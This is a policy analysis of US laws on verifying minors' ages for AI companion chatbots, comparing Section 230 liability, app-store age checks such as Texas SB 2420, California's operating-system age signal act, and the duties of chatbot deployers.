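Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information that someone else provided. Its definition of an information content provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, which seems to describe a company whose chatbot composes a reply. Reason magazine reports that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the section, agrees that it does not protect such companies. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not raised Section 230 in its defence, and took this to mean that the company expected the argument to fail.

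Courts have not settled the point, which *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an August survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls an issue of first impression. The closest rulings involve social networks. In 2024, a federal court in California held that X kept its immunity when it used generative AI to moderate posts. In March 2026, a California court ruled in *Bouck v. Meta* that Meta might lose its immunity where its AI tools had helped produce advertisements, depending on how much the tools contributed.

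A company whose companion app runs on a rented model could argue instead that the model provider wrote the words and the app only passed them on. The provider could reply that the app's instructions created the character. It would be hard for either company to avoid responsibility, because the phrase "in whole or in part" means that more than one company can be responsible for the same sentence. A company whose chatbot quotes a web page word for word has a better claim to protection.

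A company with a reasonable Section 230 argument may still have to wait for an appeal court to hear it. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's immediate appeal against a trial judge's rejection of its immunity defence to several claims (*People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, opinion by Judge Nguyen, 2026).

App stores are in a stronger position, since they distribute other companies' products. The best guide is the Northern District of California's *In re Google Play Store Simulated Casino-Style Games Litigation* (2025), in which players sued Apple, Google and Meta over apps that sell virtual chips for simulated slot machines. Under the court's test, Section 230 bars a claim if the duty in question comes from the store's role as a publisher, or if the store could meet that duty only by monitoring other people's content.

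The court had already ruled that the players could not sue over the promotion of the apps. In September 2025 it held that they could sue over the payments, on which the stores took a 30% commission. Processing a payment is not publishing, and the stores could let developers use outside payment firms, which would avoid the problem without requiring the stores to inspect any app. The case was before the Ninth Circuit in July 2026. In *Section 230 Does Not Immunize App Stores for Selling Illegal Casino Chips* (2026), the privacy group EPIC urged the judges not to extend the immunity.

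On this reasoning, parents who sued Apple merely for listing or recommending a companion chatbot would probably lose. A claim that a store had misrepresented an app as suitable for 12-year-olds might survive, because the court noted that Section 230 does not bar claims over a defendant's own false statements. A statute that orders stores to check account holders' ages looks even less vulnerable to a Section 230 defence, because a store can find out a customer's age without examining any apps.

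## The case for checking age at the app store

Utah passed the first law requiring app stores to check their customers' ages, and Texas, Louisiana and Alabama have since passed similar ones. These laws also make the store ask a parent before a minor downloads an app. The Texas law took effect in June 2026.

*The Case for App Stores to Age Gate Harmful Online Products* (Thayer, 2025) argues at length for these laws. Joel Thayer is president of the Digital Progress Institute, which helped design the legislation.

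### Two stores and millions of apps

Google's store offers more than 1.8 million apps and Apple's nearly 2 million, according to figures that Winecoff and Cooper collected. If every app had to check ages, a regulator would have to supervise an enormous number of companies. If the stores did it instead, the regulator could concentrate on Apple and Google. Thayer quotes Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, calling app stores "the single choking point" of the mobile ecosystem.

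Apple and Google also already know a good deal about their customers. Apple requires an adult to help a child under 13 open an account, and the adult must show that they are an adult with a credit card or a government ID. Google uses cards and IDs too. If someone changes the birth date on a Google account in a way that affects whether they count as an adult, Google locks them out until it has verified their age.

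Thayer adds that both companies agreed with the FTC in 2014 to obtain consent before charging for purchases inside apps, and infers that they can tell children from adults. That doesn't follow, since a store can ask for the account holder's password without knowing anyone's age. The family accounts are better evidence, but mainly for younger children, because a 15-year-old who set up a phone alone may have given the store only a typed birth date.

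Checking once is also easier for families. A teenager with 30 apps might otherwise have to send a face scan or an ID card to dozens of companies. If the app store checks age instead, it holds the evidence and sends each app what Thayer calls a digital "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". That message also makes it harder for a company to avoid learning that a user is a child. According to Thayer, the legislation treats the message as actual knowledge, so a social network with a minimum age of 13 could no longer claim it didn't know it had ten-year-old users.

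Legislators are probably most drawn to the argument that the app store is the point of sale. In the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the Texas bill's sponsor complains that shops must check age before selling alcohol or cigarettes, while children face no such check online. Thayer observes that nobody relies on Philip Morris to keep cigarettes from children, because that is the shop's job. Downloading an app also usually means accepting a contract, and a bank would not lend to a child without involving a parent.

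The comparison with a shop is only partly right, because a cashier asks for ID for beer but not for bread, whereas the Texas law makes the app store check everyone who opens an account, even if they only want a calculator. Thayer says this breadth is deliberate, because a law that treats a Bible app and TikTok alike regulates contracts, not speech, and so has a better chance in court. This helps explain why legislators did not choose the narrower duty that Lichtman and Posner's reasoning would support, which would cover only apps from developers the courts cannot reach.

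### Meta's interest in moving the duty

Social media companies have lobbied hard for app stores to check users' ages. When an Alabama legislator first introduced such a bill in 2025, Meta's global director of youth safety policy, Nicole Lopez, testified for it, telling a House committee, "This is what parents want" (Everett, 2026, *Apple and Google’s trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law*). Meta, X and Snap also sent Alabama lawmakers a joint letter of support. Winecoff and Cooper attribute policymakers' interest in this approach to sustained lobbying by service providers, "most notably Meta".

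A store check moves much of the cost of assessing age, and some of the blame for mistakes, from Meta to Apple and Google. Meta would benefit both as a social network and as a provider of AI chatbots. Apple and Google opposed the Alabama bill and have just as obvious an interest in keeping the duty away from their stores. We can't tell from these interests who could check age more cheaply, but they are a reason to be careful with either side's claims about how easily the other could do it.

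The laws have support outside the industry. Alabama's legislature passed its bill unanimously. In *Congress should pass the App Store Accountability Act*, Burch (2026), an Alabama sheriff, called for a federal version to put parents in control of what their children download.

Meta would not get everything it might want from age checks at the app store. It would learn from the age signal which of its users are under 13, which brings duties under COPPA that it has spent years disputing. Under the Texas law, social media platforms must also still carry out age checks that other laws require.

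### How the Texas law works

Suppose a 15-year-old in Houston gets a new phone and wants a companion chatbot. The Texas Legislature's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025), also known as SB 2420, requires the following:

1. When the teenager opens an account, the store uses "a commercially reasonable method" to verify their age band. The bands are the same as California's, and a 15-year-old is a "younger teenager".
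2. The store links the account to a parent's account. It must verify that the parent is an adult and has legal authority to make decisions for this child.
3. When the teenager tries to download the chatbot, the store asks the parent. It can show them the app's age rating, the content behind that rating, what personal data the app would collect and how the developer protects it.
4. If the parent agrees, the teenager can download the app. The store must ask again for each further download and each purchase, including purchases inside the app.
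5. The store lets the developer look up the user's current age band and whether a parent has consented. If the parent later withdraws consent, the store tells the developer.

Verifying a parent's authority may be harder than verifying age. A credit card is some evidence that the cardholder is an adult, but not that they have custody of a particular child.

Even if a family goes through only one age check, parents must still approve each download separately, because the law forbids a store to obtain a single consent for several downloads. The parents of two teenagers who each want 30 apps have to answer 60 requests, and more if the teenagers buy anything. Some parents will study each request, and others will soon approve everything without reading it.

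The law exempts two kinds of app from parental consent. The first is for reaching emergency services or a crisis hotline, and must work without an account, collect little data, and involve a government body, a nonprofit or an authorised emergency provider. The second is for college entrance and placement tests run by certain nonprofits. A commercial chatbot that offers emotional support would not normally qualify for either, even if a teenager turned to it in a crisis.

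Developers must also give each app and in-app purchase an age rating based on the four bands, and tell the store what content led to the rating. They must build a system that uses the store's information to verify each user's age band and parental consent. They may use that information only to apply age restrictions, comply with the law or set up safety features, and must delete the personal data once they have verified the user. A chatbot company that wants to keep a teenager's filters on will presumably have to ask the store again, or record only that the account gets the teenage version.

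Checking age at the app store shifts only part of the work from millions of developers to two companies. Apple and Google check users' ages, but every developer with an app in either store still has to rate the app and connect it to the store's system.

A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under Texas consumer law, and the act sets no fine of its own. A store is not liable for failures in checking age or obtaining consent if it applies widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith. A developer has a defence if it relied in good faith on information from the store. If the store wrongly reports that the 15-year-old is an adult, both companies may escape liability under the act.

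### Apple's checks in Texas and the accounts they may miss

The Texas law was supposed to start on January 1, 2026, but a federal judge blocked it, and an appeals court later allowed the state to enforce it, according to Cobler and Nguyen (2026) in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*. Washenko (2026) reported on June 3 in *Apple begins requiring age verification for App Store use in Texas* that Apple had started its checks, a day before the law took effect. Texans must now confirm they are over 18 to download apps or make in-app purchases, according to Greenbaum (2026) in *Apple's App Store Now Requires Age Verification, But Only In One State*.

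Thayer had predicted much less trouble for adults, quoting the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's remark that with device-based checks "nobody else is inconvenienced". The remark fits a system in which parents mark their children's devices and nobody else has to do anything. Texas chose to sort every new customer by age, so adults have to take part too.

Older accounts may be exempt from the law. Cobler and Nguyen describe it as requiring stores to verify the ages of all users, but the text applies when someone "creates an account", and the consent rules apply to people whom that check identifies as minors. Read literally, the law does not require Apple or Google to check an account that a teenager opened in 2024. A store may still check it, because running different rules for old and new accounts might not be worth the trouble. The act also excludes emancipated minors, whom Texas law treats as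 adults for general purposes, from its definition of minors.

Most teenagers who will use a chatbot next year probably already have an app store account. If the stores checked only new accounts, the law would cover few teenagers at first, and coverage would improve slowly as younger children got their first phones. Teenagers would also have good reason to keep their old accounts, because opening a new one would trigger the check.

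### The other states and the federal bill

| State law | In force | Main duties of the store |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 2420 | June 4, 2026 | Check age when someone opens an account; obtain a parent's consent for each download and purchase |
| Utah SB 142 | Not yet in force in early July 2026 | Similar to the Texas law |
| Louisiana HB 570 | Not yet in force in early July 2026 | Similar to the Texas law |
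| Alabama HB 161 | Due on January 1, 2027 | Check the age band of every account holder; obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app |

Alabama's law covers every account holder in the state, so it avoids the uncertainty in Texas over old accounts. But it also requires far more adults to verify their age at once.

Alabama's law will take effect before the state has settled how the checks should work. A store may use a commercially available method or a system that follows rules from the state's attorney general, Steve Marshall. Everett reports that Marshall is still gathering evidence for those rules and has asked which methods stores use now, how long they should keep the data, and how to stop minors from bypassing the checks without burdening adults. The public can reply until January 8, a week after the law takes effect. In October, the Computer & Communications Industry Association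 (CCIA, 2026), a trade group whose members include Apple, Google and Amazon, announced a lawsuit against the law.

A federal law would replace this patchwork, or at least add a common minimum. The App Store Accountability Act, H.R. 3149, would also make stores link a minor's account to a parent's. The House Energy and Commerce Committee passed it by 26 votes to 23 in March 2026, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup Recap*. Senator Mike Lee of Utah leads the Senate version. My Democracy's *Should App Stores Verify Users' Ages and Get Parental Consent for Minors?* lists no action on that version since its referral to a committee in May 2025.

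The full House has since backed a different approach. In June it voted 267 to 117 for the KIDS Act, which would make online platforms adopt policies against certain harms to children and would require new parental controls, including for AI chatbots (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). Influential senators oppose the bill as too weak.

Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The app store bill's lead sponsors in both chambers are Republicans, so its supporters will probably need to find new allies as well as reintroduce it.

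### What a store knows about a chatbot

A store can learn a lot about a chatbot app before anyone downloads it. A federal appeals court found, in a case that Thayer cites, that Apple reviews each app for security, privacy, content and reliability. A reviewer can read the description, check what data the app collects and try a few conversations. But the reviewer cannot see what the chatbot will write to a lonely 15-year-old three months later, and the store has no part in that conversation.

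The Texas law has developers rate their own apps. A developer breaks the rule if it knowingly misrepresents the rating, and is protected if it consistently follows widely adopted industry standards. Thayer gives film and video game ratings as examples of such standards. A chatbot's developer has to rate it before its replies exist, so even an honest developer can easily get the rating wrong. Character.AI's old 12+ rating would not fit the law's categories, which put 12-year-olds in the "child" band and 13-year-olds in the next one, so the developer would have to choose between the two.

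A chatbot can also change substantially after a parent approves it. Developers must warn the store before making a significant change to an app's terms of service or privacy policy, and the store must then ask the parent again. If a companion app starts storing a new type of personal data to remember past conversations, and revises its privacy policy to say so, the parent should get a new request. But if the company switches to a model more willing to engage in romantic role play, it may not need to change either document. The law counts a material change to the "user experience" as significant but, read literally, only if the terms or the policy also change.

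Consent for each download also doesn't give parents much control inside a companion app. A single app can offer thousands of characters, some of them written by other users. A parent who approves the app for its history tutor also approves its romantic characters.

A store can only allow or block a whole app, so any restriction inside the chatbot is up to its developer. If the parent consents, the chatbot company learns that the user is 13 to 15, but the Texas law does not specify what a chatbot should do differently for that age group. Any such duty has to come from another law, like California's Adam's Law. On its own, the store check lets parents see which apps their children want and refuse them.

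A request from the app store is still useful because some parents have never heard of companion chatbots and may first learn from it that their child is interested in one. A teenager can avoid the request by using a browser, though.

It isn't always clear which companies count as app stores. Texas defines an app store as any public website, app or electronic service that distributes other developers' software to users of mobile devices. The law firm Pillsbury warns that this definition could unintentionally include some non-traditional stores. A chatbot with a directory of other companies' small apps might count. Its maker would then have to verify users' ages and link minors' accounts to their parents' accounts, as Apple does.

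### Objections over personal data

Cobler and Nguyen report that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, compared the Texas law to having to "show government identification to enter a bookstore". It's a fair criticism of a rule that covers every app. A check limited to companion chatbots would affect far fewer adults, but a legislature that singled out those chatbots would lose the legal advantage Thayer sees in treating all apps alike.

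Some app developers object too. ACT | The App Association (2026), a trade group, argued that the federal bill would effectively make small developers collect and store sensitive data about their users' ages. It ran an advertising campaign for a rival bill, the Parents Over Platforms Act. Supporters reply that developers would receive only an age signal, never an ID card. Texas also requires developers to delete the personal data they receive, which partly answers the complaint about storage.

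Winecoff and Cooper raise a narrower objection, which is harder to answer, that many of these proposals give age information to apps that don't need it. In Texas a developer must verify every user's age band even for a weather app, so many more companies learn which of their users are children. The law forbids them to share that data or use it for advertising, but a dishonest developer could do both, and Apple or Google might never find out. Sending the age band only to apps legally required to act on it would remove most of this risk. Companion chatbots would still receive it, at least in states that regulate them.

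### Would the duty protect Apple and Google from competition?

The case for checking age at the app store depends on there being very few app stores. Apple forbids rival stores on iPhones in most countries, and Google allows them on Android but makes them inconvenient to use. Laws in the European Union and Japan, and court rulings in cases brought by Epic Games, have begun to force both companies to admit competitors. Winecoff and Cooper warn that age-check requirements that only Apple and Google can easily meet would work against these efforts to increase competition.

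Requiring app stores to check age could make it harder for new stores to compete. Suppose, hypothetically, that it costs $5 million to build a system that verifies ages, links parents to children and records each consent. That is 5 cents per account for a store with 100 million accounts, but $50 per account for a new store with 100,000. The new store could instead pay a verification provider for each check, but that would help less with the parent accounts than with age. Families would also have to repeat the whole process to use the new store, and many would not bother.

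Some proposals would be worse for new stores than the Texas law. Bills in New York and Michigan would require app stores to check a user's age during device setup, often before a rival store is installed. Texas requires the check when someone opens an account with the store, so a new store can at least comply.

Texas also tried to prevent abuse. Its law provides that nothing in the part on app stores allows a store to use the required measures in an "anticompetitive" manner. This could help a chatbot company if Google, for instance, made consent for rival chatbots needlessly slow. But it doesn't address the cost of building the system, and it may not help with built-in assistants. A teenager needs a parent's consent to download ChatGPT but not to use an assistant that came with the phone, so a company that makes both the phone's software and a chatbot gains an advantage without doing anything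 improper.

Thayer treats Apple and Google's market power as a reason to make them check users' ages, and cites the antitrust cases against them as evidence of that power. But if those cases succeed, there will be more app stores, and some of the efficiency of checking in only two places will disappear. Winecoff and Cooper argue that age checks should not depend on the market staying so concentrated.

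Complying would cost new app stores much less if they could reuse an age check that someone had already made. The operating system is the obvious source, since every store on the phone runs on it. Apple and Google may not want to share their account systems with competitors, so a law would probably have to require it.

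## The case for an age signal from the operating system

New app stores need the operating system to share age information, and California's Digital Age Assurance Act will require it. The operating system must give a user's age band to any app store on the device that asks, and to developers of the apps in that store. The Act does not require the store to check ages itself, or a minor to get a parent's consent before downloading an app.

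Winecoff and Cooper argue that if a law has to involve a company besides the app provider, that company should be the operating system provider. Every app runs on an operating system and can get information about the device from it, whereas people can install many apps without an app store. Winecoff and Cooper would require the operating system provider only to pass on an age signal. The app provider would still be responsible for protecting minors and could use a different age check instead.

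Suppose a mother sets up a phone for her 12-year-old son and enters his birth date. The phone can then report to every chatbot app he installs that he is under 13, and it automatically reports the next age band once he turns 13. No chatbot company needs to see his face or passport, and his mother does not get a request for every download, as she would in Texas. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, such a signal would fill "a basic infrastructure gap", because the state has several laws to protect children online but services have no standard way to tell which users are children.

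All this relies on self-declaration, which has a poor record online. Rescorla, lead author of *Age Assurance Online*, explains in *How not to mandate device-based age assurance* (Educated Guesswork) why it may work better on a device. A child who visits a website alone can type any birth date, but a parent who buys a phone and sets it up can enter the right one. To avoid the restrictions, a parent has to enter a false age, which is a more deliberate choice than leaving parental controls off. But some parents do help their children get around age checks, and some teenagers buy and set up their own phones.

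Google and Meta both supported the California bill, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*. The bill lets Google avoid the parental consent system that Texas requires, and it lets Meta receive an age band without checking anyone's age.

### What California's act requires

Governor Newsom signed the act in October 2025 and an amending bill, AB 1856, on September 10, 2026. Some commentary still quotes earlier drafts, including one that put duties on device makers. The enacted version, California Legislature's *AB-1043 Age verification signals* (2025), puts them on operating system providers, app stores and developers. With the changes in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), it will work as follows:

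1. When someone sets up an account on a new device, the operating system requires the "account holder" to enter the birth date or age of the device's primary user. The account holder is either an adult or the parent or guardian of a minor.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of the four age bands.
3. The app store requests the band and passes it to any developer that asks.
4. The developer of each app requests the band, from the store or the operating system, when the user downloads the app to a device and opens it.
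5. The developer uses the band to comply with other laws that protect minors.

The act does not require anyone to check the birth date or whether the person entering it is an adult. A 15-year-old who sets up a phone alone does not meet the definition of an account holder, but he can enter 1990 as his birth year and every app will receive "18 and over".

Poor coverage of existing phones may be a bigger weakness. The operating system must require an age when someone sets up a new device. For devices set up before 2027, it only has to let the account holder enter one, and it has until July 1, 2027 to offer that option. A parent who ignores the notification breaks no rule. Chatbot companies may therefore learn little from the signal about most teenagers until those teenagers replace their phones. The Texas law may have a similar gap for teenagers who keep their old store accounts.

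AB 1856 also affects the web. If a teenager uses a chatbot's app and then logs in to the same account on its website from the same phone, the company must apply the age signal it received through the app. If the teenager has never installed the app, the website gets no signal. EFF (2026) dropped its opposition to the bill after legislators removed wider duties for browsers and websites and exempted open-source operating systems.

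Another new rule bars companies covered by the act from prompting users to change their age information. This stops a companion app from suggesting that a 17-year-old change his age to unlock romantic role play. Read literally, the rule also stops the app from suggesting that a child whose phone reports "18 and over" ask a parent to correct the error.

The act prohibits developers from sharing the signal with a third party for a purpose the act does not require. This protects privacy, but it could create a problem for a companion app that runs on another company's model. If the model provider offers a safer version for teenagers, the app's developer would want to tell the provider which users are teenagers, and the act does not clearly permit that. The developer might avoid this by selecting the safer version for those users itself, but that choice would still reveal to the provider that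 they are probably minors.

The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $7,500 for each child affected by an intentional one. Families cannot sue under the act.

### How other states have changed the design

Colorado and Illinois have passed similar laws, and New York and Michigan have considered bills.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | How the operating system learns the age | Who must request or act on the signal |
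|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1043, as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Someone enters it | Developers of apps in an app store |
| Colorado SB 26-051 | Signed; duties start July 1, 2028 | Someone enters it | Apps from commercial stores that process personal data |
| Illinois HB 5511 | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2028 | Someone enters it | Certain websites, online services and apps that minors use |
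| New York S. 8102-B | Not passed; last recorded in a Senate committee | An age check when someone activates the device | Developers of all apps |
| Michigan SB 284 and HB 4429 | Not passed; last recorded in committee | The manufacturer determines or estimates it | Websites, services and apps with mature content |

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-051*, which the governor approved in June, has the most careful privacy provisions. An adult can select "18 or over" without giving a birth date. Apps that process no personal data and most business software do not have to request the signal.

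Illinois went further than California on websites. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5511* (2026) gives covered services until July 1, 2028 to start requesting age signals. Its definition of "covered manufacturer" includes device makers, operating system providers and app stores, the grouping that Winecoff and Cooper criticised. New York's sponsors have since dropped that grouping from their bill, which now names only the operating system provider.

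New York State Senate's *S. 8102--B* (2025) differs most from California's act because it does not accept self-declaration. The operating system provider would have to carry out age assurance that meets the standards of either the state's existing law on social media feeds or new rules from the attorney general. Rescorla expects this to mean something like a face scan or a government ID under the rules proposed for the existing law. The bill would apply to every laptop, phone and tablet, and to existing devices within 180 days.

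New York's bill would stop a 15-year-old who enters 1990 as a birth year, but it would do so by making adults prove their age to use a laptop, even if they never open a chatbot. Much of the appeal of an operating system signal is that services don't have to collect documents. The bill would keep that benefit for services, but the operating system company, or a firm it hires, would have to collect the evidence.

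New York's bill was still in committee after the legislature adjourned in early June, according to the New York State Senate. Michigan's bills went to a committee in March, according to Free Speech Coalition's *Michigan SB284/HB4429*. Both states' two-year sessions end this month, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### What Apple's and Google's interfaces send

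Apple and Google built interfaces for age signals before the effective date of California's act. Apple released Declared Age Range with iOS 26 in September 2025. An app specifies up to three ages at which its rules change, such as 13, 16 and 18, and the phone asks for permission to share the user's age range. If the user or parent agrees, the app receives a range, such as 13 to 15, and an indication of whether the user or a guardian declared it. If they refuse, the app receives only notice of the refusal. For a child in a family group, the parent can choose to always share the range, decide each time, or never share it.

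Google introduced Play Age Signals later that year to comply with the app store laws. When an app requests a user's status, the reply shows whether Google has verified that the user is an adult or a parent supervises the account. For a supervised account, the reply also includes an age band and whether a parent's approval is pending or refused. The user is not asked separately to share this information. Parents exercise control by supervising the account and approving apps. At launch, the interface gave age information only about users in places where a law required it.

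California's act is closer to Google's approach on consent. The operating system must give the age band to a developer who requests it, and the act does not mention a right to refuse. In Illinois, the device can share the signal only after the user consents, according to EPIC's *Illinois Governor Signs Age-Appropriate Design Code into Law* (2026). A right to refuse protects privacy, but the chatbot company must then decide how to treat people who refuse. A teenager can get around the whole system by tapping "Don't share" unless the company gives those people the minors' version or asks for another kind of check.

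Apple's note about who declared the age is also useful, because a chatbot company has more reason to trust "18 and over" from some sources than from others. California requires operating system companies to send an age band but not this note, and it tells them to send only the minimum information necessary to comply, so a cautious operating system company might leave the note out.

Google's interface, Play Age Signals, is part of the Play store, not Android. California lets a developer request the signal from either the store or the operating system, so this interface might be enough for apps from the Play store. Android would still have to supply a signal to rival stores and their apps.

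### Apps, websites and devices that do not fit

Rescorla thinks checking age on the device can work and has some technical advantages. He objects mostly to how legislators have written the requirements.

The most obvious problem is that a calculator, like weather apps in Texas, has to request an age it will never use, and its developer has to write and maintain the code for that request. On desktop computers, it is often hard to say what counts as an app. Rescorla asks, for example, whether LaTeX, a system for typesetting documents, would have to request the user's age.

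AB 1856's ban on unnecessary requests for the signal doesn't solve this, because it covers only requests that neither the act nor another law requires, and the act still requires the developer of every app in a store to make one. Colorado's exemption for apps that process no personal data is more useful, though it doesn't cover a calculator app that shows targeted ads.

Rescorla would let developers either apply the minors' protections to everyone or request the signal and apply them only to minors, a choice Adam's Law already gives companion chatbots. The developer of a calculator would not have to request the signal, because a calculator already treats everyone the same. To stop companies from avoiding knowledge of users' ages, as many did under COPPA, he suggests that the law treat failure to request an available signal like actual knowledge.

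Apps also need the user's state to apply the right rules. A phone can usually determine its location, but only about half of apps have permission to access it. A chatbot that requests a user's location just to comply with an age law collects more personal data than before. Rescorla proposes that the operating system send apps the user's state along with the age band.

Websites have no agreed format for an age signal. An app can call a function in the operating system, but a website communicates with a browser, which often comes from a different company than the operating system. The browser would have to get the user's age band from the operating system and send it to the site, either with each page request or only on request. Rescorla thinks a standard would probably not be very hard to design, but it would take time. Laws that put duties on device makers and websites also often leave out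 the browser. Illinois covers websites, so companies there have until July 2028 to find a solution.

Adding the setup question and the signal to an existing phone requires a software update, which many old phones no longer receive. When Rescorla wrote, Android 9, released in 2018, still had 4% of the Android market, and over 40% of Android devices ran versions that no longer received security updates. California's July 2027 deadline for existing devices has no explicit exception for these phones. Michigan's bill handles this better, because manufacturers would have to add the feature to older devices only when they next updated the operating system (Michigan Legislature, 2025).

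A child can also defeat self-declaration by resetting the device. Almost every phone and computer lets its owner erase everything. After a reset, the setup screen asks for a birth date, and a 14-year-old can enter a different one. The operating system could require a parent's passcode before a reset, as some parental controls already do. Rescorla found no law that required this for devices set up for a child, and California's amended act does not require it either.

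A teenager who resets a phone loses whatever isn't backed up and has to set everything up again. As with borrowing an ID, more teenagers would probably reset a phone to get around blocking than to avoid safer defaults.

### Why a birthday is hard to hide

Age bands are meant to keep users' birth dates private, but a company can work out a user's birth date if its app checks the band often enough. Suppose a chatbot receives "13 to 15" on March 3. That band covers three years, so there are about 1,100 possible birth dates. If the chatbot receives "16 to 17" on March 4, the company can tell that the user turned 16 that day and therefore knows the exact date of birth.

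The Alabama app store law allows a developer to make routine requests for age data only once every 12 months. When a birthday moves a user into a new age band, the app learns only that the birthday fell between two requests. However, the app may keep using the old band until the second request. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, this delay ranges from 0 to 12 months and averages 6.

A user enters a new age band at 13, 16 and 18. If an app requests the user's band once a year, someone who uses it throughout will spend an average of 18 months in the wrong band between turning 13 and turning 19, a quarter of that time. The total may be much higher or lower for an individual user, because each user's delay is about the same every time. If an app asks every September 1, a teenager born on September 2 gets the right band almost a year late all three times.

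More generally, an app that checks every *T* days can determine the birthday to within *T* days, and the average delay is *T*/2.

| How often the app asks | What a band change reveals | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | The exact birthday, or within a day of it | Up to a day |
| Every 30 days | The birthday to within 30 days | 15 days |
| Every 12 months | The birthday to within 12 months | 6 months |

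These delays always make the user seem too young. For a company worried about a child's safety, that is the less harmful mistake, but it may keep an 18-year-old from using something they have a right to use, or a 13-year-old from joining a service that refuses younger children.

Rescorla suggests keeping the yearly limit but letting users ask an app to check again. Someone who has just turned 18 can then get the adult version at once, and anyone who wants to hide their birthday can wait a few weeks. Apple's interface works in a similar way. It normally reveals a new age range only on the anniversary of the original declaration, but users can choose to update it sooner.

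The operating system could also update everyone's band on the first day of each month. However often an app checked, it would then learn only the user's month and year of birth, and the average delay would be about two weeks. This seems better than a yearly limit for most purposes, although the month and year could still help a company identify someone when combined with other data.

California has not dealt with this problem. AB 1856 allows periodic requests for the signal "to maintain compliance" and does not limit their number, though it does not require an app to make a request at every login. A developer could probably defend a daily request as a way to keep the age band accurate.

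### Desktop computers and open-source systems

Winecoff and Cooper would apply the operating system duty only to mobile devices. In the United States, 95% of teenagers have access to a smartphone. In Britain, 90% of parents of 13- to 17-year-olds say their child goes online with a phone, and 59% say with a laptop. Phones are also harder to tamper with, because most people get their apps from the built-in store and cannot easily change the operating system.

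A teenager with full control of a laptop can reinstall Windows, replace it with Linux, or run a program that ignores the signal. Making the signal as hard to evade on a laptop as on a phone would mean restricting what software the laptop's owner can run. That would be a severe restriction to impose for an age check, especially on programmers and businesses that rely on that freedom.

Limiting the duty to phones makes more sense for social media than for chatbots. Winecoff and Cooper point to nighttime notifications and endless scrolling, which are worst on a device that a teenager carries everywhere. A long chatbot conversation works just as well on a laptop, where many teenagers do their homework. A phone-only rule would probably cover most social media use but might miss much chatbot use.

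California and Colorado both continued to cover desktops but exempted open-source operating systems. California's original act had alarmed volunteers who maintain such systems because it covered anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system. The developers of MidnightBSD, a small open-source system, responded by forbidding its use in California.

The exemption may cover more than legislators intended. Under it, any "person or entity" that distributes "an operating system or application" under an open-source licence does not count as an operating system provider. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that Microsoft and Google might try to use this wording. Both distribute some open-source applications, so the exemption, read literally, covers them for every system they make, including Windows. A court would probably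 reject a reading that exempts two of the main companies the act was meant to cover, but none has considered it yet.

Colorado's exemption applies only if the distributor also places no restrictions on installing modified versions of the software. A company that publishes some of its code but locks its devices would therefore find it harder to use. But this exemption, too, refers to a company that distributes "an operating system or application", so a company could still claim it on the basis of one unrestricted open-source program.

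The California exemption is also too narrow because it covers operating system providers but not app developers. The owner of a free, open-source chat program in an app store must still make it request an age band. On Linux, there may be no operating system provider with a duty to answer, and on Windows, a teenager who can program could delete the request from the code. Colorado avoids this by exempting open-source applications too.

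### Assistants built into the operating system

An operating system company can read the birth date entered at phone setup and turn on the under-18 settings in its own assistant. The case for making the operating system company responsible is strongest here, because the same company knows the user's age and controls what the assistant says.

California's act does not clearly require the company to do this. As amended, it defines "application" to exclude software components that a store does not offer to consumers as stand-alone applications. Legislators probably had in mind the background parts of larger programs, but the exclusion also fits an assistant that exists only as part of the phone's software. An assistant that people can also download from the store is more clearly covered by the act. The act could therefore impose different duties for two assistants that do the same things because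 only one is available in the app store.

Even an assistant that counts as an application may never trigger the duty to request a signal, because nobody downloads it. The act's equal-treatment rule may close this gap, since it requires an operating system company to impose at least the same restrictions and obligations on its own applications as on other companies' apps. If rival chatbots must request a user's age band when first opened, the company's own assistant should too. But this rule also refers to "applications", so an assistant that falls outside the definition may not be covered.

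If an operating system company sends age signals to other developers' apps but doesn't use them in its own assistant, a 15-year-old who opens a rival's app will get the teenage version, while the assistant on the same phone may treat him as an adult. A legislature could prevent this by stating that the age entered at setup counts as actual knowledge of the user's age for every service the company runs on the device.

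This is more complicated when the assistant passes questions to another company's chatbot, as Apple's Siri has been able to do with ChatGPT since late 2024. If the teenager never downloads or opens the other company's app, nothing triggers a request for the age band. The operating system company cannot legally send it unprompted either, because California forbids sharing it with a third party for a purpose the act does not require. The operating system company could still refuse to pass on a minor's question, or filter the answer before showing it.

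## The case for making the deployer check

A chatbot's deployer can decide how the chatbot talks to a user, and it sees what the user types. An operating system company can tell the app that a user is 13 to 15, but it cannot control the chatbot's replies. Several states now require deployers to find out which of their users are minors, and the main argument for this requirement is that no other company has as much control over the product.

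### Control of the conversation

Winecoff and Cooper argue that the companies behind apps create the circumstances in which chatbots and social media harm young people, so those companies should be responsible for the protections.

Under Adam's Law, many of those protections depend on what the chatbot writes. From July 2027, a deployer that admits minors must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, using excessive flattery or discouraging the child from taking breaks, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). An app store could remove the app but could not take any of these measures.

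The same is true in a crisis. Suppose a 14-year-old writes that she intends to end her life. If the deployer determines that the threat is credible and imminent, Adam's Law requires it to notify a parent whose account is linked to hers, or to give her a direct way to reach a crisis line. Only a company with access to the conversation can make that judgement. According to Transformer, OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI needed a way to analyse conversations on a large scale to produce that figure.

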